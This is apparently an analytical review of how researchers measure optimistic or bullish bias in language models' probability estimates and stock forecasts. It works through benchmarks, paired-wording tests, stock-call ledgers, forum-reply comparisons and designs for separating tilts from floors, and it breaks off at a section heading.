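The two salience ratings need not add up to 100, since a risky investment can have both large opportunities and large risks. Qwen3-Next-80B's score of +42.3 means that its ratings averaged about 71, so it considered both important, but the score doesn't show which it considered more important. It is also somewhat unclear how the researchers obtained these ratings, because the salience prompt in the appendix asks for the three most important factors and whether each is positive or negative, not for a number.

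Cho and Koshiyama don't publish the separate ratings for either kind of question. The scores they do publish don't show whether the models lean toward caution when they give advice and toward opportunity when they weigh significance.

### A habit of agreeing

In surveys, people tend to agree with a statement whatever they believe, which psychologists call acquiescence, or agreement bias. A model with this bias would rate success as too likely when asked about success, and failure as too likely when asked about failure, so Skew would be positive. Agreement bias could therefore produce the 14 positive scores in OptimismBench without any optimism. Cho and Koshiyama write that their paired design separates optimism from this kind of overclaiming, but the formula adds together the two errors that agreement bias causes.

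Whether models have such a habit is uncertain. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested several models in English, German and Polish and found that they leaned toward answering "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. A preference for "no" may not matter in OptimismBench, where the answers are numbers.

The way the probabilities are obtained can even move their total from below 100% to above it. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B about 480 pairs of statements such as "the label is entailment" and "the label is not entailment", where the label described how two sentences were related or what a set of medical texts concluded. When the probabilities were taken from the model's internal probability of starting its answer with "yes", the two in each pair added up to 26 points less than 100% on average, and the model in effect answered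 "no" to both statements in 196 pairs. When the model wrote out its probabilities, they added up to 5 points more than 100%. By OptimismBench's formula, the same model would count as strongly pessimistic with the first method and mildly optimistic with the second, even though the questions have nothing to do with success or failure.

*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) uses the same quantity as Skew but interprets it as sensitivity to wording. It studies simulated networks in which each model agent repeatedly estimates the probability of a claim after seeing its neighbours' estimates. Qwen3-4B's probabilities for a claim and its opposite added up to 118% on average, equivalent to a Skew of +18. On 48 real claims from fact-checking organisations, the sum was 119%. The excess was 35 points for claims that fact-checkers had found to be true and 2 points for claims they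 had refuted. In the simulated network, restoring the source text to the prompt turned the excess into a shortfall of 11 points. A version of Qwen3-4B scored −15.5 on OptimismBench, so the sign depends heavily on the material as well as on the model.

Imel and Qi also test a repair that averages the first answer with 100 minus the second. They prove that for any pair of answers, this lowers the squared error, averaged over the two wordings, by a quarter of the squared mismatch. For a mismatch of 10 points, about what GPT-5.4 shows on OptimismBench, the error falls by only 0.0025, on a scale where always answering 50% has an error of 0.25. The repair makes the answers consistent but doesn't reduce a directional tilt.

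### Consistent answers are not necessarily neutral

A model that can see its first answer can easily make the second consistent with it. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, asked GPT-5 to estimate Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's chances of winning particular states in the 2020 American presidential election. The sum of its two estimates for each state differed from 100% by an average of 0.004 points, compared with 25 points for people who had answered the same questions shortly before the election. But these six questions came first and GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers, so it could have subtracted one candidate's chance from 100 to get the other's. The sums therefore don't show whether GPT-5 favoured either candidate.

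Models can also be consistent when each question comes in a separate conversation. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models a stock's returns over the previous 60 days and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They treated the answers as betting prices and calculated how much profit a bettor could guarantee. For example, if a model gives an event a 60% probability and its opposite 50%, a bettor can sell a one-dollar bet on each for a total of 110 cents and pay out only 100. The guaranteed profit is 10 cents on two dollars of bets, or 5% of the total stake. In general, this percentage is at least half the gap between the sum of the two probabilities and 100%.

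This profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B's answers about an event and its opposite must therefore have added up to within about 0.4 points of 100 on average, although it scored +6.3 on OptimismBench. The past returns probably gave it numbers to start from, much as the stated probabilities do in OptimismBench's control items. Telling it how often past returns had fallen in each range made its answers even more consistent, and so did asking about an event and its opposite together. A user's note saying "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" caused one of the largest increases in inconsistency.

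### The 2024 test with reversed events

An earlier paper, *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024), tested PaLM 2, a Google model whose training data ended in July 2022, on events from a prediction market among Google employees. The researchers asked the model for the probability that each event would happen, such as a candidate becoming president, and then for the probability that it would not. On average, PaLM 2 gave 25% to the events and 60% to their opposites. The sum was about 86%, whereas a habit of agreeing with whatever outcome the question named would have pushed it above 100%.

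Pratt and colleagues concluded that PaLM 2 was biased toward low probabilities. On OptimismBench's formula it would score about −14, further below zero than Sonnet. But averaging the two wordings puts PaLM 2's estimate that the events would happen at 32.5%, almost the same as the employees' market average of 32.8%. Compared with the employees, the model had practically no lean toward or against the events, even though its answers to the two wordings were 14 points apart.

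The published error scores imply that only about a quarter of the events occurred, so the averaged forecast and the market were both 7 or 8 points too high. PaLM 2's answers to the original wording had a lower squared error than the market (0.122 against 0.133), but its answers to the reversed wording had a higher one (0.181). Pratt and colleagues attribute the model's apparent success with the original wording to its tendency to give low numbers, which happened to suit a set of events that mostly did not occur.

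## Comparing model judgements with outcomes and with people

Paired questions can't show whether a model's estimates are too high, because nobody knows the true odds in an invented scenario. Forecasts of real events can be checked once the outcomes are known. Forecasting researchers subtract the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, from the stated probability. A single difference means little, since even if 70% is the correct probability, a 70% forecast will be off by +0.7 or −0.3. Averaged over many questions, this signed error equals the average forecast minus the base rate, so a consistent bias gives an average above or below zero.

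*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) applies the measure to three models, using yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average errors were +0.071, +0.118 and +0.140, so the models rated "yes" 7 to 14 percentage points too likely. They were also considerably less accurate than the site's community forecast. But "yes" isn't always good news, since a question may ask whether a ceasefire will hold or whether a war will begin. The result shows a bias toward predicting that events will happen, which could come from the tendency to overestimate the probability of whatever outcome the question names. A test for optimism would compare the errors on questions where "yes" is welcome with the errors on questions where it isn't.

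Accuracy is hard to interpret without the base rate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 questions from prediction markets, of which 40% ended in "yes". The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was right on 69.3%, but someone who answered "no" every time would have been right on 60%. Forecasting a 40% chance of "yes" on every question would give an average squared error of 0.24. Opus's error was slightly lower, at 0.227, and every other model tested had an error above 0.24.

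### Nine months of live stock calls

Zhang's ledger links model judgements about shares to their outcomes. From 17 February to 24 November 2026, Zhang's trading system asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately for daily calls on a list of large American stocks that grew from 15 to 24. A call counts as right if the price had moved in the predicted direction about one trading month later. A date counts as "after a fall" if the Nasdaq-100, a technology-heavy index, had dropped over the previous month. Other dates count as "calm".

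| Source | Calls | Share of "sell" | Right in calm markets | Right after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1,109 | 1.8% | 48.1% | 62.8% |
| Gemini | 685 | 8.5% | 49.7% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek | 746 | 27.5% | 55.8% | 62.1% |
| The study author's own calls | 833 | 0.4% | 51.3% | 65.8% |
| Base rate: all stock-days that ended in a rise | – | – | 53.2% | 61.9% |

Claude and Gemini bought almost every time they made a call, so their accuracy rose and fell with the market. Buying so often isn't a mistake in itself, since a caller who knows only that prices rise more often than they fall will be right most often by always buying. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of gains and losses. Zhang found that a simulation that spent the same amount on every Claude "buy" and never sold lost 11.7% of the money spent, although 54% of Claude's calls had been right.

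Claude's 48.1% in calm markets is below the base rate even though nearly all of those calls were buys. This can happen because the base rate counts all 2,085 stock-days in calm markets, and Claude made a scored call on only 530 of them.

All three models made a call on the same stock on the same day 189 times. In calm markets 97.0% of these joint calls were unanimous buys, and after a fall 95.6% were. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means they were always right and wrong together. Zhang converts the correlation ρ into an effective number of independent voters, 3/(1 + 2ρ), which comes to 1.03. If three voters were each right about 60% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 64.9% of the time, because two correct votes would often outweigh one mistake. The models' majority was right 59.9% of the time, no better than a single model.

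Models can show such a high correlation without reasoning alike, because three models that always recommend buying will be right and wrong on the same days. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was a more moderate 0.64, and it is based on very few sell recommendations.

Shared errors also weaken majority voting on tasks other than judging a rise or a fall. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Adding a second strong model may therefore do little to offset the first model's bullish or bearish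 bias.

### What a unanimous "buy" adds

If three models share only a small tilt toward "buy", they all answer "buy" only when the news is fairly good, so a unanimous buy is informative. A large shared tilt removes that information because the models then agree on "buy" for nearly every stock-day. Their unanimous buys succeed about as often as stocks rise, as do the buys of a single strongly tilted model. If 97 of 100 joint calls are unanimous buys and 53 of the 100 stocks rise, at most 53 of the 97 buys can be right, or 54.6%.

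The measured results seem to contradict this. Unanimous buys were right 61.9% of the time in calm markets and 69.0% after a fall, 8.6 and 7.0 points above the base rates in the table. But those base rates cover all stock-days, including the many on which at least one model made no call. Zhang's counts allow a fairer comparison. Among joint calls with a known outcome, the stock rose in 61 of 100 cases in calm markets (61.0%) and 42 of 61 after a fall (68.9%). Unanimous buys beat these shares by less than one point in calm markets and about a tenth of a point after a fall.

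The advantage of 7 to 9 points must therefore come from which stock-days received calls from all three models. The ledger leaves out "hold" answers. Claude's scored calls cover about a quarter of the stock-days, and Gemini's and DeepSeek's cover fewer than a fifth each. If a model answers "buy" when the news is good and "hold" when it is unsure, its choice between the two can be informative even if it never answers "sell". Chance could also explain the advantage. With 97 independent calls, a success rate would vary by about 5 points from luck alone, but these calls may not be independent because they cover overlapping months.

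Leaving out holds also hides disagreement. DeepSeek made roughly 135 sell calls with a known outcome in the two market conditions. Claude and Gemini both made a buy or sell call in at most six of those cases, and at least one of them held in the rest. The 97% agreement rate covers only the days on which all three models made a buy or sell call, so they may agree much less often about stocks in general.

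DeepSeek was the only model whose share of sells varied much. When that share was higher, the Nasdaq-100 tended to do worse over the following month (a correlation of −0.35). This fits the idea that a less biased model's calls can be more informative. The evidence is weak because DeepSeek typically made four calls a day, and Zhang describes the result as borderline.

The sample probably makes the models look more bullish than a broader one would. Zhang chose the stocks and added more during the year. Most are technology companies, which models favoured over everyday consumer goods in the balanced test. The period also contains only one sell-off, when the Nasdaq-100 fell 19.7% between 7 October and 20 November. A longer decline might have produced more sells.

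### AI and human replies to the same posts

Only 3 of Zhang's 833 manual calls were sells. Compared with that record, even Claude looks slightly bearish. A comparison with people therefore depends on which people the researcher chooses, and an ordinary model can look bullish next to a group of sceptics.

In *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?*, Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2025) studied users of r/wallstreetbets, a Reddit forum where small investors discuss shares. They collected posts from 2013 to 2022 that made an argument about a single company, and found 15,206 with at least one direct human reply. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small assistant model, reply to each post "as if you were participating in the discussion".

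Balasubramaniam and colleagues used a language model to score the replies. They gave it the post, with or without a reply, and asked it to choose whether the stock was more likely to rise or fall in the short run. The probability it assigned to a rise was the bullishness score. They ran the whole comparison with two scoring models, Mistral-7B-Instruct itself and the base model it was built from. The table shows how far each kind of reply moved the score from that of the post alone, averaged over three levels of randomness in generating the replies.

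| Who wrote the reply | Change, assistant as reader | Change, base model as reader |
|---|---|---|
| Human users | −0.234 | +0.065 |
| Base model | −0.014 | +0.087 |
| Assistant | +0.031 | +0.173 |
| Assistant, told it is a professional investor | −0.007 | +0.144 |

With the assistant as reader, AI replies raised the average bullishness score by 0.031, and human replies lowered it by 0.234. The resulting gap of about 0.265 is the study's main result. It is large on a scale from 0 to 1, and it comes mostly from the human replies. The AI replies raised the score on slightly fewer than half of the posts. With the base model as reader, both kinds of reply made the conversation more bullish, but AI replies raised the score by 0.108 more than human replies did.

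Balasubramaniam and colleagues also checked whether the assistant was just agreeing with the post's author. An agreeable model should be more bullish than other people on bullish posts and more bearish than them on bearish ones. Instead, the gap on bearish posts was +0.269 with the assistant as reader and +0.100 with the base model, almost the same as on bullish posts.

Many of these "bearish" posts were nearly neutral. The label applied to every score up to 0.5, and only a tenth of all posts in the larger collection scored below 0.342. The finding still held among the third of posts with the clearest direction, where the gap on bearish posts was +0.273 and +0.086.

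Agreement seems to matter more for GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that wrote replies to 2,000 of the posts. Its gap was +0.563 on bullish posts and +0.172 on bearish ones. If agreement raises the gap on bullish posts as much as it lowers it on bearish ones, the general bullish gap is about 0.37 and the agreement effect is about 0.20. GPT-4o-mini also read the replies in this check, so the sizes of these effects aren't comparable with Mistral's.

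Balasubramaniam and colleagues offer a simple formula for combining the two influences:

view behind the reply = (1 − τ) × default + τ × user's view

Here τ is the weight the model gives to the user. With a default of 0.7 and τ of 0.5, a bearish post at 0.3 leads to a view of 0.5, and a very bullish one at 0.9 leads to 0.8. A bullish default thus raises bearish conversations but lowers extremely bullish ones. The proposed explanation for a rise in both adds a preference for decisive wording, which pushes the written reply further from 0.5 than the view behind it. The assistant did use words such as "clearly" and "definitely" three times as often as the base model, but only about 0.3 times per 100 words.

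### The professional-investor prompt and the base model

Adding the sentence "You are a professional investor" to the prompt reduced the assistant's gap to the human replies from +0.265 to +0.228. Balasubramaniam and colleagues conclude that this prompt cannot remove the other 86% of the gap. That figure takes the human replies as the target, and the measured effect of the prompt depends on both the target and the reader. If the target is to leave the bullishness of the post unchanged, the prompt moved the assistant from +0.031 to −0.007, replacing its bullish lean with a tiny bearish one. With the base model as reader, the prompt removed 27% of the gap to the human replies but only about a sixth of the assistant's upward shift.

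Comparing the base model's replies with the human ones helps show whether ordinary training text is enough to produce the gap. With the base model as reader, its replies were only 0.022 more bullish than the human ones on average, and the difference disappeared at the highest level of randomness. With the assistant as reader, the base model's gap was +0.221, not far below the assistant's +0.265. The assistant's replies were more bullish than the base model's under both readers, by 0.086 with the base model as reader and 0.044 with the assistant. Post-training therefore seems to have added some bullishness in this pair of models, but the estimate of how much of the gap already existed depends on the reader.

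Besides their training, the two models differed in prompt format (chat for the assistant, plain text to continue for the base model) and in reply length, with the base model's replies about a third longer. The professional-investor sentence slightly increased the base model's bullishness on average, perhaps because a model that only continues text doesn't treat the sentence as an instruction.

### Choosing a human yardstick

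The forum's users are a poor standard of neutrality. People choose which posts to answer, and those who disagree with a post may be more likely to reply. Nearly half of the posts had no direct reply and dropped out of the comparison. Forum comments are also full of jokes and slang, which a small language model can misread. This seems to matter, because the readers' scores differ by 0.30 on the effect of the human replies and by only 0.14 on the effect of the assistant's.

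Share prices could show whether the assistant's replies or the human replies were closer to the truth, but Balasubramaniam and colleagues instead tested whether stocks with higher scores had higher returns the next day. Scores that included the assistant's reply were associated with higher returns, while the association for human replies was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Adding 0.2 to every score would make all the conversations more bullish without changing either result, so the analysis can't detect a constant bias. About 83% of the posts were also matched to same-day returns, so some posters may have been reacting to earlier price moves.

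Comparing models with professional analysts gives a different result from comparing them with the forum. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) had models forecast earnings per share from company filings and ranked each forecast among analysts' earlier forecasts. The average rank was the 43rd percentile. About 35% of the models' forecasts were below the lowest analyst's and 24% were above the highest. The models were mildly bearish compared with these analysts, but according to research cited by Hu and Zhao, analysts' forecasts tend to be too high. If so, a neutral forecaster would also rank below the middle.

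### When the lean belongs to the analyst

A model can also copy analysts' opinions from the material it reads, which can look like a bias of its own. When Hu and Zhao replaced the true rating in each report with a false one, GPT-5 gave the false rating 33.5% of the time. It had disagreed with the analyst in only 12.6% of cases when the reports contained no rating, so coincidence could explain at most 12.6 of the 33.5 percentage points. Mistral-7B gave the false rating 60.4% of the time. Gemma-7B gave it 11.5% of the time, which is low enough to be coincidence.

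Since most of the true ratings were bullish, most of the false ones were neutral or bearish. A model that copied the ratings would look less bullish on the altered reports, although neither the model nor the facts about the company had changed. Removing the rating doesn't fully solve the problem, because the analyst also chose the arguments. One report on the software company Oracle still describes "a sense of relief" about a deal with TikTok after its "hold" rating is removed.

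Hu and Zhao went further and removed every sentence that contained a strongly opinionated word. Accuracy against later returns rose from 34.2% to 36.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 33.9% to 35.9% for GPT-4. They take this as a sign of more independent judgement, but accuracy could also have risen because the models answered "neutral" more often. Judged by later returns, only 30% of the reports counted as bullish and 40% as neutral, so answering "neutral" every time would have scored 40%. The analysts scored 33.1%, and shuffling their ratings at random among the reports would have scored 32.7%.

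A model can therefore gain accuracy just by answering "bullish" less often. If it changed 20% of its answers from "bullish" to "neutral" at random, it would gain about 2 points even if its analysis of the companies were no better. Counting each model's bullish, neutral and bearish answers before and after the filtering would show how much of the improvement came from this shift.

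## How a tilt changes positive and negative numbers

Counting labels such as "bullish" and "neutral" shows how often a model leans one way, but not how far. A trading program usually needs a number as well, such as a stock's expected return next month. A tilt can change the sign of that number, its size, or both.

### What each answer format shows

Suppose the evidence on four stocks justifies forecasts of −3%, −0.5%, +0.5% and +3%. One biased model adds a tilt of 1 percentage point to every forecast. Another replaces negative forecasts with zero. A third forecasts the falls correctly but doubles the rises.

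| | Evidence only | Added tilt of 1 | Floor at zero | Rises doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock A | −3 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Stock B | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Stock C | +0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Stock D | +3 | +4 | +3 | +6 |
| Average forecast | 0 | +1 | +0.875 | +0.875 |
| Average as −1, 0 or 1 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

The two sets of forecasts have nearly the same average but different signs. Subtracting 1 from every forecast removes the added tilt completely. The same subtraction turns the floored forecasts into −1, −1, −0.5 and +2, whose average is almost neutral, but stock C now has the wrong sign and stocks A and B still have identical forecasts.

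A buy-or-sell question records only the sign of a forecast. The model with the added tilt buys three of the four stocks, which gives a π of +0.5. The model that doubles rises has a π of zero, although its forecasts are too high on average. The floored model has to break a tie on two stocks, but its answers don't show this. The news-trading prompt in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) uses this format, with "P" for a positive return and "N" for a negative one.

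Scoring answers as −1, 0 or 1 allows a neutral answer, but the average is +0.5 for both the added tilt and the floor. Only the number of times each answer appears distinguishes them, because the floored model never answers −1. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) used this format with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The researchers gave it twelve months of S&P 500 index returns and asked whether the market would rise, stay level or fall over the next six months. Over 438 questions, the average score was +0.37, compared with about +0.06 in a survey of individual investors. The published average and spread imply that GPT-4o answered "bullish" about half the time, "neutral" a third of the time and "bearish" one time in seven.

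Most of the +0.37 score may come from extrapolating past returns. In Chen and colleagues' fitted equation, the score rises by about 0.40 if all twelve past returns are one percentage point higher. The market gained an average of 0.73% a month, which accounts for about 0.29 of the score. After twelve months of zero returns, the equation would give a score of only about +0.08.

A probability from 0 to 100 shows a lean too weak to change a label, but it doesn't measure the size of the possible gains and losses. A stock with a 60% chance of gaining 1% and a 40% chance of losing 3% will probably rise, yet its expected return is −0.6%. The probability a model gives can also depend on which outcome the question names, and Skew measures this effect.

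Researchers can sometimes read these probabilities directly from the model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, read them for the answers "up", "down" and "unknown". If the probabilities are 30%, 10% and 60%, the printed answer is "unknown", but the model still leans toward "up". Their prompt contained only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, so it tested memory. Kodak's shares soared the day after it announced a large government loan in July 2020, and Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of about 99.99% for that day. A lean toward "up" on past dates can therefore reflect knowledge of what happened. Chen and colleagues left names and dates out of their prompts for this reason.

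A signed forecast keeps the most information. With a tilt of 10 points, the four forecasts above would become +7, +9.5, +10.5 and +13, all positive but with the stocks still in the right order. A buy-or-sell answer loses that order. Zhang proves that as a shared bias grows, the average return of the stocks that all models buy approaches the average return of all stocks. A ranking keeps the order but can't show an added tilt.

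### GPT-4o's shortage of negative forecasts

Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for signed forecasts. In the 2024 version of their study, they drew stocks at random from 100 months between 1926 and 2023 and gave the model up to ten years of monthly returns for each. They asked for the expected return next month, a low value with a 1-in-10 chance of a worse result, and a high value with a 1-in-10 chance of a better one. In the revised version, *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025), they repeated the exercise on a smaller sample so that they could try more prompts.

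| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Usable stock-months | 9,959 | 485 |
| Average forecast | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Average of the past returns shown | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Average return the next month | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Forecasts below zero | 0.45% | 0.62% |
| Low forecast (10th percentile of past returns) | −11.5% (−11.0%) | −10.8% (−10.7%) |
| High forecast (90th percentile of past returns) | +11.9% (+14.5%) | +10.3% (+14.1%) |

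The lack of negative forecasts isn't an error in itself, though it looks like the clearest sign of bias. An expected return is an average over all possible outcomes, and investors usually demand a positive average for holding risky shares. Monthly returns in the 2025 sample had a standard deviation of about 11%. If every stock had an expected monthly return of 1.1% and returns followed a bell curve, 46% of stocks would fall in any given month, even though the correct forecast for each one would be positive.

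The past averages are a fairer comparison for the forecasts than the outcomes are, and few past averages were negative either. In the 2025 version, 95% were above +0.25%. The forecasts do show some evidence of a floor at zero. Their 5th percentile was 0.00 in both versions and fewer than 1% were below zero, so at least 4% must have been zero or rounded to it. But zero is also a natural answer for a model that finds no pattern in the numbers.

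A floor at zero can't explain much of the excess in the average, however. Fewer than 5% of the past averages in the 2025 sample were negative. Even if each had been a full point below zero, raising them all to zero would have added less than 0.05 points to the overall average, while the gap between the forecasts and the past averages was 0.61 points. The median forecast was 2.12%, compared with a median past average of 1.29%, so the excess also appears among ordinary stocks, whose past averages were well above zero.

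To show that the model should have given more negative numbers, a researcher would have to use only information available beforehand to pick a group of stocks that later lost money on average. Positive forecasts for that group would be wrong. The group would have to be large, because with 485 forecasts, even the overall gap of 0.88 points between forecasts and later returns could have been chance (p = 0.11). The 2024 sample gave a much clearer result, but stocks tend to move together within a month, so 100 months of data contain less information than the number of stocks suggests.

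Chen and colleagues also plotted each forecast against the stock's past average. The fitted line had a slope below one, so the model's forecasts exceeded the past average most when that average was low. A good forecaster's line would also have a slope below one, because ten years of returns are a noisy guide and it makes sense to pull extreme averages toward the middle. For example, a forecaster who weighted a stock's own average equally with a general average of 1.2% would predict 0.8% for a stock that had averaged 0.4%, and 2.1% for one that had averaged 3%. But this forecaster's line would fall below the past averages for the best performers, while GPT-4o's line stayed above them throughout. That is better evidence of a tilt than the slope or the missing negatives.

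The forecast looks bullish judged by its expected return but bearish judged by its range. If the model had added a constant to every possible return, the low and high values would have risen too. Instead, in the 2025 version, the high value was almost 4 points too low and the low value was about right. The midpoint between them was −0.3%, compared with +1.7% for the past returns.

Changing the form of the question also changed the lean. When Chen and colleagues asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, the mean forecast was 4.11%. At that rate a stock would grow about 125-fold in ten years, compared with about 5-fold at the past average of 1.38%. Forecasts were below the past average when the model saw the last twelve months as a chart of prices, but above it when the model saw the same data as a chart of returns. The forecasts from the two charts differed by 1.76 percentage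 points, nearly three times the gap in the main test. Asking the model to forecast a price instead of a return made little difference. Adding a fixed number to every forecast can't produce these differences between forms of the question.

### Signed forecasts from newer models

In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) let models look up prices, indicators and news before forecasting a stock's return over periods from one day to about six months. GPT-5.6, Claude-Fable-5 and GLM-5.3 predicted gains in 69% to 70% of 396 tasks, while 51% of the stocks rose. The models also gave plenty of negative forecasts, so a floor at zero does not explain the excess of predicted gains.

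Their errors were very lopsided. GPT-5.6 got the direction right 78.2% of the time. If it never forecast exactly zero, these figures imply that it predicted a gain for about 40% of the stocks that fell and a loss for about 4% of those that rose. The objection that expected returns are usually positive is weaker here because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks in which the available evidence supported the move that followed. If their screening worked, the evidence pointed to a fall in about half the tasks.

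The forecasts were also small, typically 37% to 44% of the size of the actual move. Guo and colleagues count this as a weakness, but a good forecast of an uncertain return should be smaller than the return itself. A stock with a 60% chance of gaining 5% and a 40% chance of losing 5% has an expected return of 1%, a fifth of either move. The study's scoring rule would penalise a 1% forecast because it gives no points for the wrong direction and more points the closer the size is to the actual move. Forecasting 1% would earn an average of 20 points out of 100, while forecasting 5% would earn 60.

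Small forecasts change sign more easily, since a model that shrinks −0.5% to −0.2% needs a much smaller tilt to turn it positive. Enlarging the forecasts afterwards doesn't correct the sign, because multiplying by a positive constant leaves every sign unchanged. When Guo and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter model, the best constant raised its score from 24.0 to 31.6, but the direction was still right only 65.1% of the time. Training the model on past stock forecasts did change the signs. It cut the share of predicted gains from 76% to 55% and raised directional accuracy to 72.1%.

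Not every model leans upward in this format. *LLM-Enhanced Black-Litterman Portfolio Optimization* (2025) built portfolios from models' daily return forecasts for 50 stocks. A Llama model produced many extreme forecasts, mostly negative, and a Gemma model's forecasts leaned downward. These results are averages of ten forecasts per stock, which can hide how often a model predicted a rise. For example, six forecasts of +0.5% and four of −1% average −0.1%, even though most of them predict a rise.

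### Separating a tilt from a floor or a stretched scale

A test that separates these errors needs as many negative cases as positive ones, and the evidence in each case must justify a known number. Real return histories rarely have negative averages, but a researcher can create ones that do by reversing the sign of every return in a history with a positive average. Because shares rise on average, the prompt should describe the numbers as something with no upward drift, such as a stock's return minus the market's.

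The researcher then fits a line to the negative cases and another to the positive ones:

forecast = a + b × evidence

Here a is the forecast when the evidence is zero, and b is the change in the forecast for each extra point of evidence. For the models in the opening example, the fits are:

| | Negative cases | Positive cases |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | a = 0, b = 1 | a = 0, b = 1 |
| Added tilt of 1 | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 1 |
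| Floor at zero | a = 0, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 1 |
| Rises doubled | a = 0, b = 1 | a = 0, b = 2 |

A model could also have both a tilt of 1 and a floor. It would then give 0, +0.5, +1.5 and +4, and its forecasts would start to rise from zero when the evidence passed −1. The test therefore needs many cases with weak evidence, where the bend is likely to be.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rank ten stocks using their past weekly returns. An extra point of gain in the latest week moved a stock up by 0.41 places, and an extra point of loss moved it down by 0.36. People in the same contests reacted more to losses (0.17 places) than to gains (0.10). GPT-4o's results suggest a slight stretch on the positive side, but a can't be estimated from rankings. A change in b also doesn't show that a tilt has gone. Gao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B extra training that changed its response to the latest month's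 return from +0.39 to −0.12. This corrects extrapolation but could leave the average forecast too high.

Separate fits can't show whether a model favours rises or just favours positive numbers. To find out, a researcher can reverse the scale by asking how far the stock will fall, so that +3 means a 3% fall and −3 means a 3% rise. The table shows how four kinds of model would answer on the reversed scale.

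| Evidence | Adds 1 to the return | Adds 1 to any number | Never predicts a fall | Never writes a negative number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | +2 | +4 | 0 | +3 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| +3 | −4 | −2 | −3 | 0 |

On the normal scale, the models that add 1 give identical answers, and so do the two with a floor. Their answers differ on the reversed scale. A model that adds 1 to any number looks bullish on the normal scale and bearish on the reversed one. If y is its normal answer and z its reversed answer, (y + z)/2 is its preference for positive numbers, and (y − z)/2 is its forecast without that preference. For stock A these are (−2 + 4)/2 = 1 and (−2 − 4)/2 = −3. The formulas do not work for a floor on the numbers, because a floor changes only some of the answers.

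A model may also answer as if the scale were not reversed. Some control cases should therefore state the return outright, and the researcher should discard the results if the model gets the signs wrong in those cases.

### Adding an instruction to be unbiased

An even-handedness instruction tells a model to avoid bias without setting a new target. In the 2025 version of their study, Chen and colleagues tested one on signed forecasts by telling GPT-4o to consider the human biases that might affect its answer and to avoid them. The average forecast was 0.58 points above the past average, compared with 0.61 without the instruction. The gap was 0.56 points when they told the model to think step by step, so the warning about bias did no better than a general request for care. They also tried a longer prompt, warning the model that stating an average directly could cause upward bias and telling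 it to picture the full range of returns first. With that prompt, the gap was 0.74 points.

These averages don't show how many forecasts were negative under each prompt, or whether the model treated good and bad histories differently. Chen and colleagues also tried the short warning with the −1, 0 or 1 format, but for that format they report how strongly the answers followed past returns, not the average score. The answers followed the latest month's return slightly more strongly with the warning than without it (9.65 against 9.17).

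A fuller experiment would give the model the same balanced set of positive and negative cases with and without the instruction, on both the normal and the reversed scale. A neutral instruction of the same length would show whether any extra text has the same effect. Each question should be in a separate conversation so that the model can't copy its earlier answers. The researcher would then count the positive, zero and negative forecasts and fit the separate lines in each condition.

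The average forecast alone isn't enough to tell whether an instruction has removed a tilt. The model with the added tilt forecasts −2, +0.5, +1.5 and +4. If the instruction removes the tilt, the forecasts become −3, −0.5, +0.5 and +3. If it only makes the forecasts smaller, they might shrink by half to −1, +0.25, +0.75 and +2. Three of the four stocks would then still have a positive forecast, and stock B would still have the wrong sign, even though the average would have fallen from +1 to +0.5.

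Counting signs can also mislead. Suppose the instruction makes the model answer zero whenever its forecast is within 1 point of zero. The forecasts become −2, 0, +1.5 and +4, and the share of positive answers drops from three-quarters to one-half, the share the evidence supports. But the three nonzero forecasts are still 1 point too high.

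## What happens when a model is told to be even-handed

Researchers have tried four kinds of instructions to make models even-handed. A general warning tells the model that people or AI systems tend to be biased. A disclosure tells it that tests have found a bias in its own answers. A role prompt asks it to answer as a neutral analyst or a rational investor. A definition explains a particular bias and asks the model to avoid it. Many prompts combine these, because a role often comes with rules about how to treat the evidence.

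Researchers can also change the text they give the model, for example by deleting the company's name or adding the other side of a one-sided story. Such changes can affect the answers even if the instructions have no effect, so a fair comparison tests them separately from the instructions.

### The same prompts in five models

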